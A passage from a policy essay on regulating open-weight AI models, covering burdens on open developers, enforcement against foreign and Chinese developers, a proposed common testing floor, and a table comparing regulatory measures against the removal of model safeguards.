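The objection that this approach favours incumbents is harder to answer. Testing each model as users will receive it makes it easier for closed models to pass, because their filters stay in place. Developers of open-weight models would therefore bear more of the burden, and companies that sell closed models would gain. That is justified if open weights are more dangerous, which is disputed. Regulators could limit the damage by publishing the tests and results, setting the threshold well above ordinary models, reviewing it as defences improve, and keeping the largest companies from choosing the evaluators.

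Every measure is somewhat less effective against foreign developers. The AI Act requires them to appoint a representative in Europe, and the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market. But a customer can still download the weights from a server in another country, and a developer with no European revenue may not care about the restriction.

### What a common floor would need from China

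Several of the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese, and where misuse depends on the least safe capable model, one country that doesn't take part can undo the others' efforts. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues find that they deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and much less with the risks peculiar to advanced AI. A common safety floor would therefore require new Chinese rules. Regulators would have to agree on which abilities are too dangerous to publish, make developers test for them with the model's refusals removed, and block the release of any model that fails.

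Compliance would be easier to check than in most arms control, because once a developer has published a model's weights, foreign institutes can download it and run the same tests themselves. Cheating on an open release is hard to hide, but by the time it is discovered, the copies can't be recalled. The governments would need to share their testing methods in advance, but each would want to keep its most sensitive tests secret, because a good test for weapons knowledge reveals what a weapon-maker needs to know.

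China also has its own reasons to agree. A pandemic would harm China too, and its banks and power grids are as vulnerable as any other country's to attacks using stripped copies. Z.ai helped write Tse and colleagues' framework, which suggests that at least one leading Chinese developer takes these risks seriously. But open release has won Chinese companies foreign customers they might not otherwise have reached. They would give up some of that advantage only if American developers accepted equally strict tests for their own open models.

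American officials treat distillation as theft, while Chinese officials treat it as normal practice, so a negotiation that combined it with limits on dangerous abilities might settle neither. A minimum standard for dangerous abilities doesn't require agreement about how a model acquired them. It could begin with biology, where both countries would lose from an accident and where leaving data out of training matters little to most customers. The European market is another possible starting point, because Chinese companies that sell there are already subject to the AI Act, and the European Commission has begun sending them questions.

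| Measure | Premise it attacks | Whom it reaches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act duties on original developers | 4; also 1, if they require durable safeguards | Developers that supply the EU market, wherever they are based | Unclear how far a developer must guard against removal |
| The one-third test for modifiers | 1, in principle | Almost nobody who strips a model | Measures computing, and removal needs very little |
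| The EU ban on nudification systems | 2 | Sellers and professional users | Covers only sexual images |
| Product liability | 2 | Businesses that sell products in the EU | Misses hobbyists and financial losses; late national laws |
| California's and New York's laws | 4 | The largest developers | Leave stripped copies as attractive as before |
| Sanctions on distillers | 3 | Named foreign companies | Can't recall weights; take no account of safeguards |
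| Licence terms | 2 | Companies with a reputation to protect | Hard to enforce against anyone else |
| Duties on hosts and cloud providers | 1 and 2 | Large platforms and rented hardware | Small models run on private computers |
| Tiered release | 1 | Developers, before they publish weights | One capable developer outside the scheme can undercut it |
| Mandatory testing of open and closed models | 1 and 4 | Every developer above the threshold | Needs China's participation and agreed consequences |
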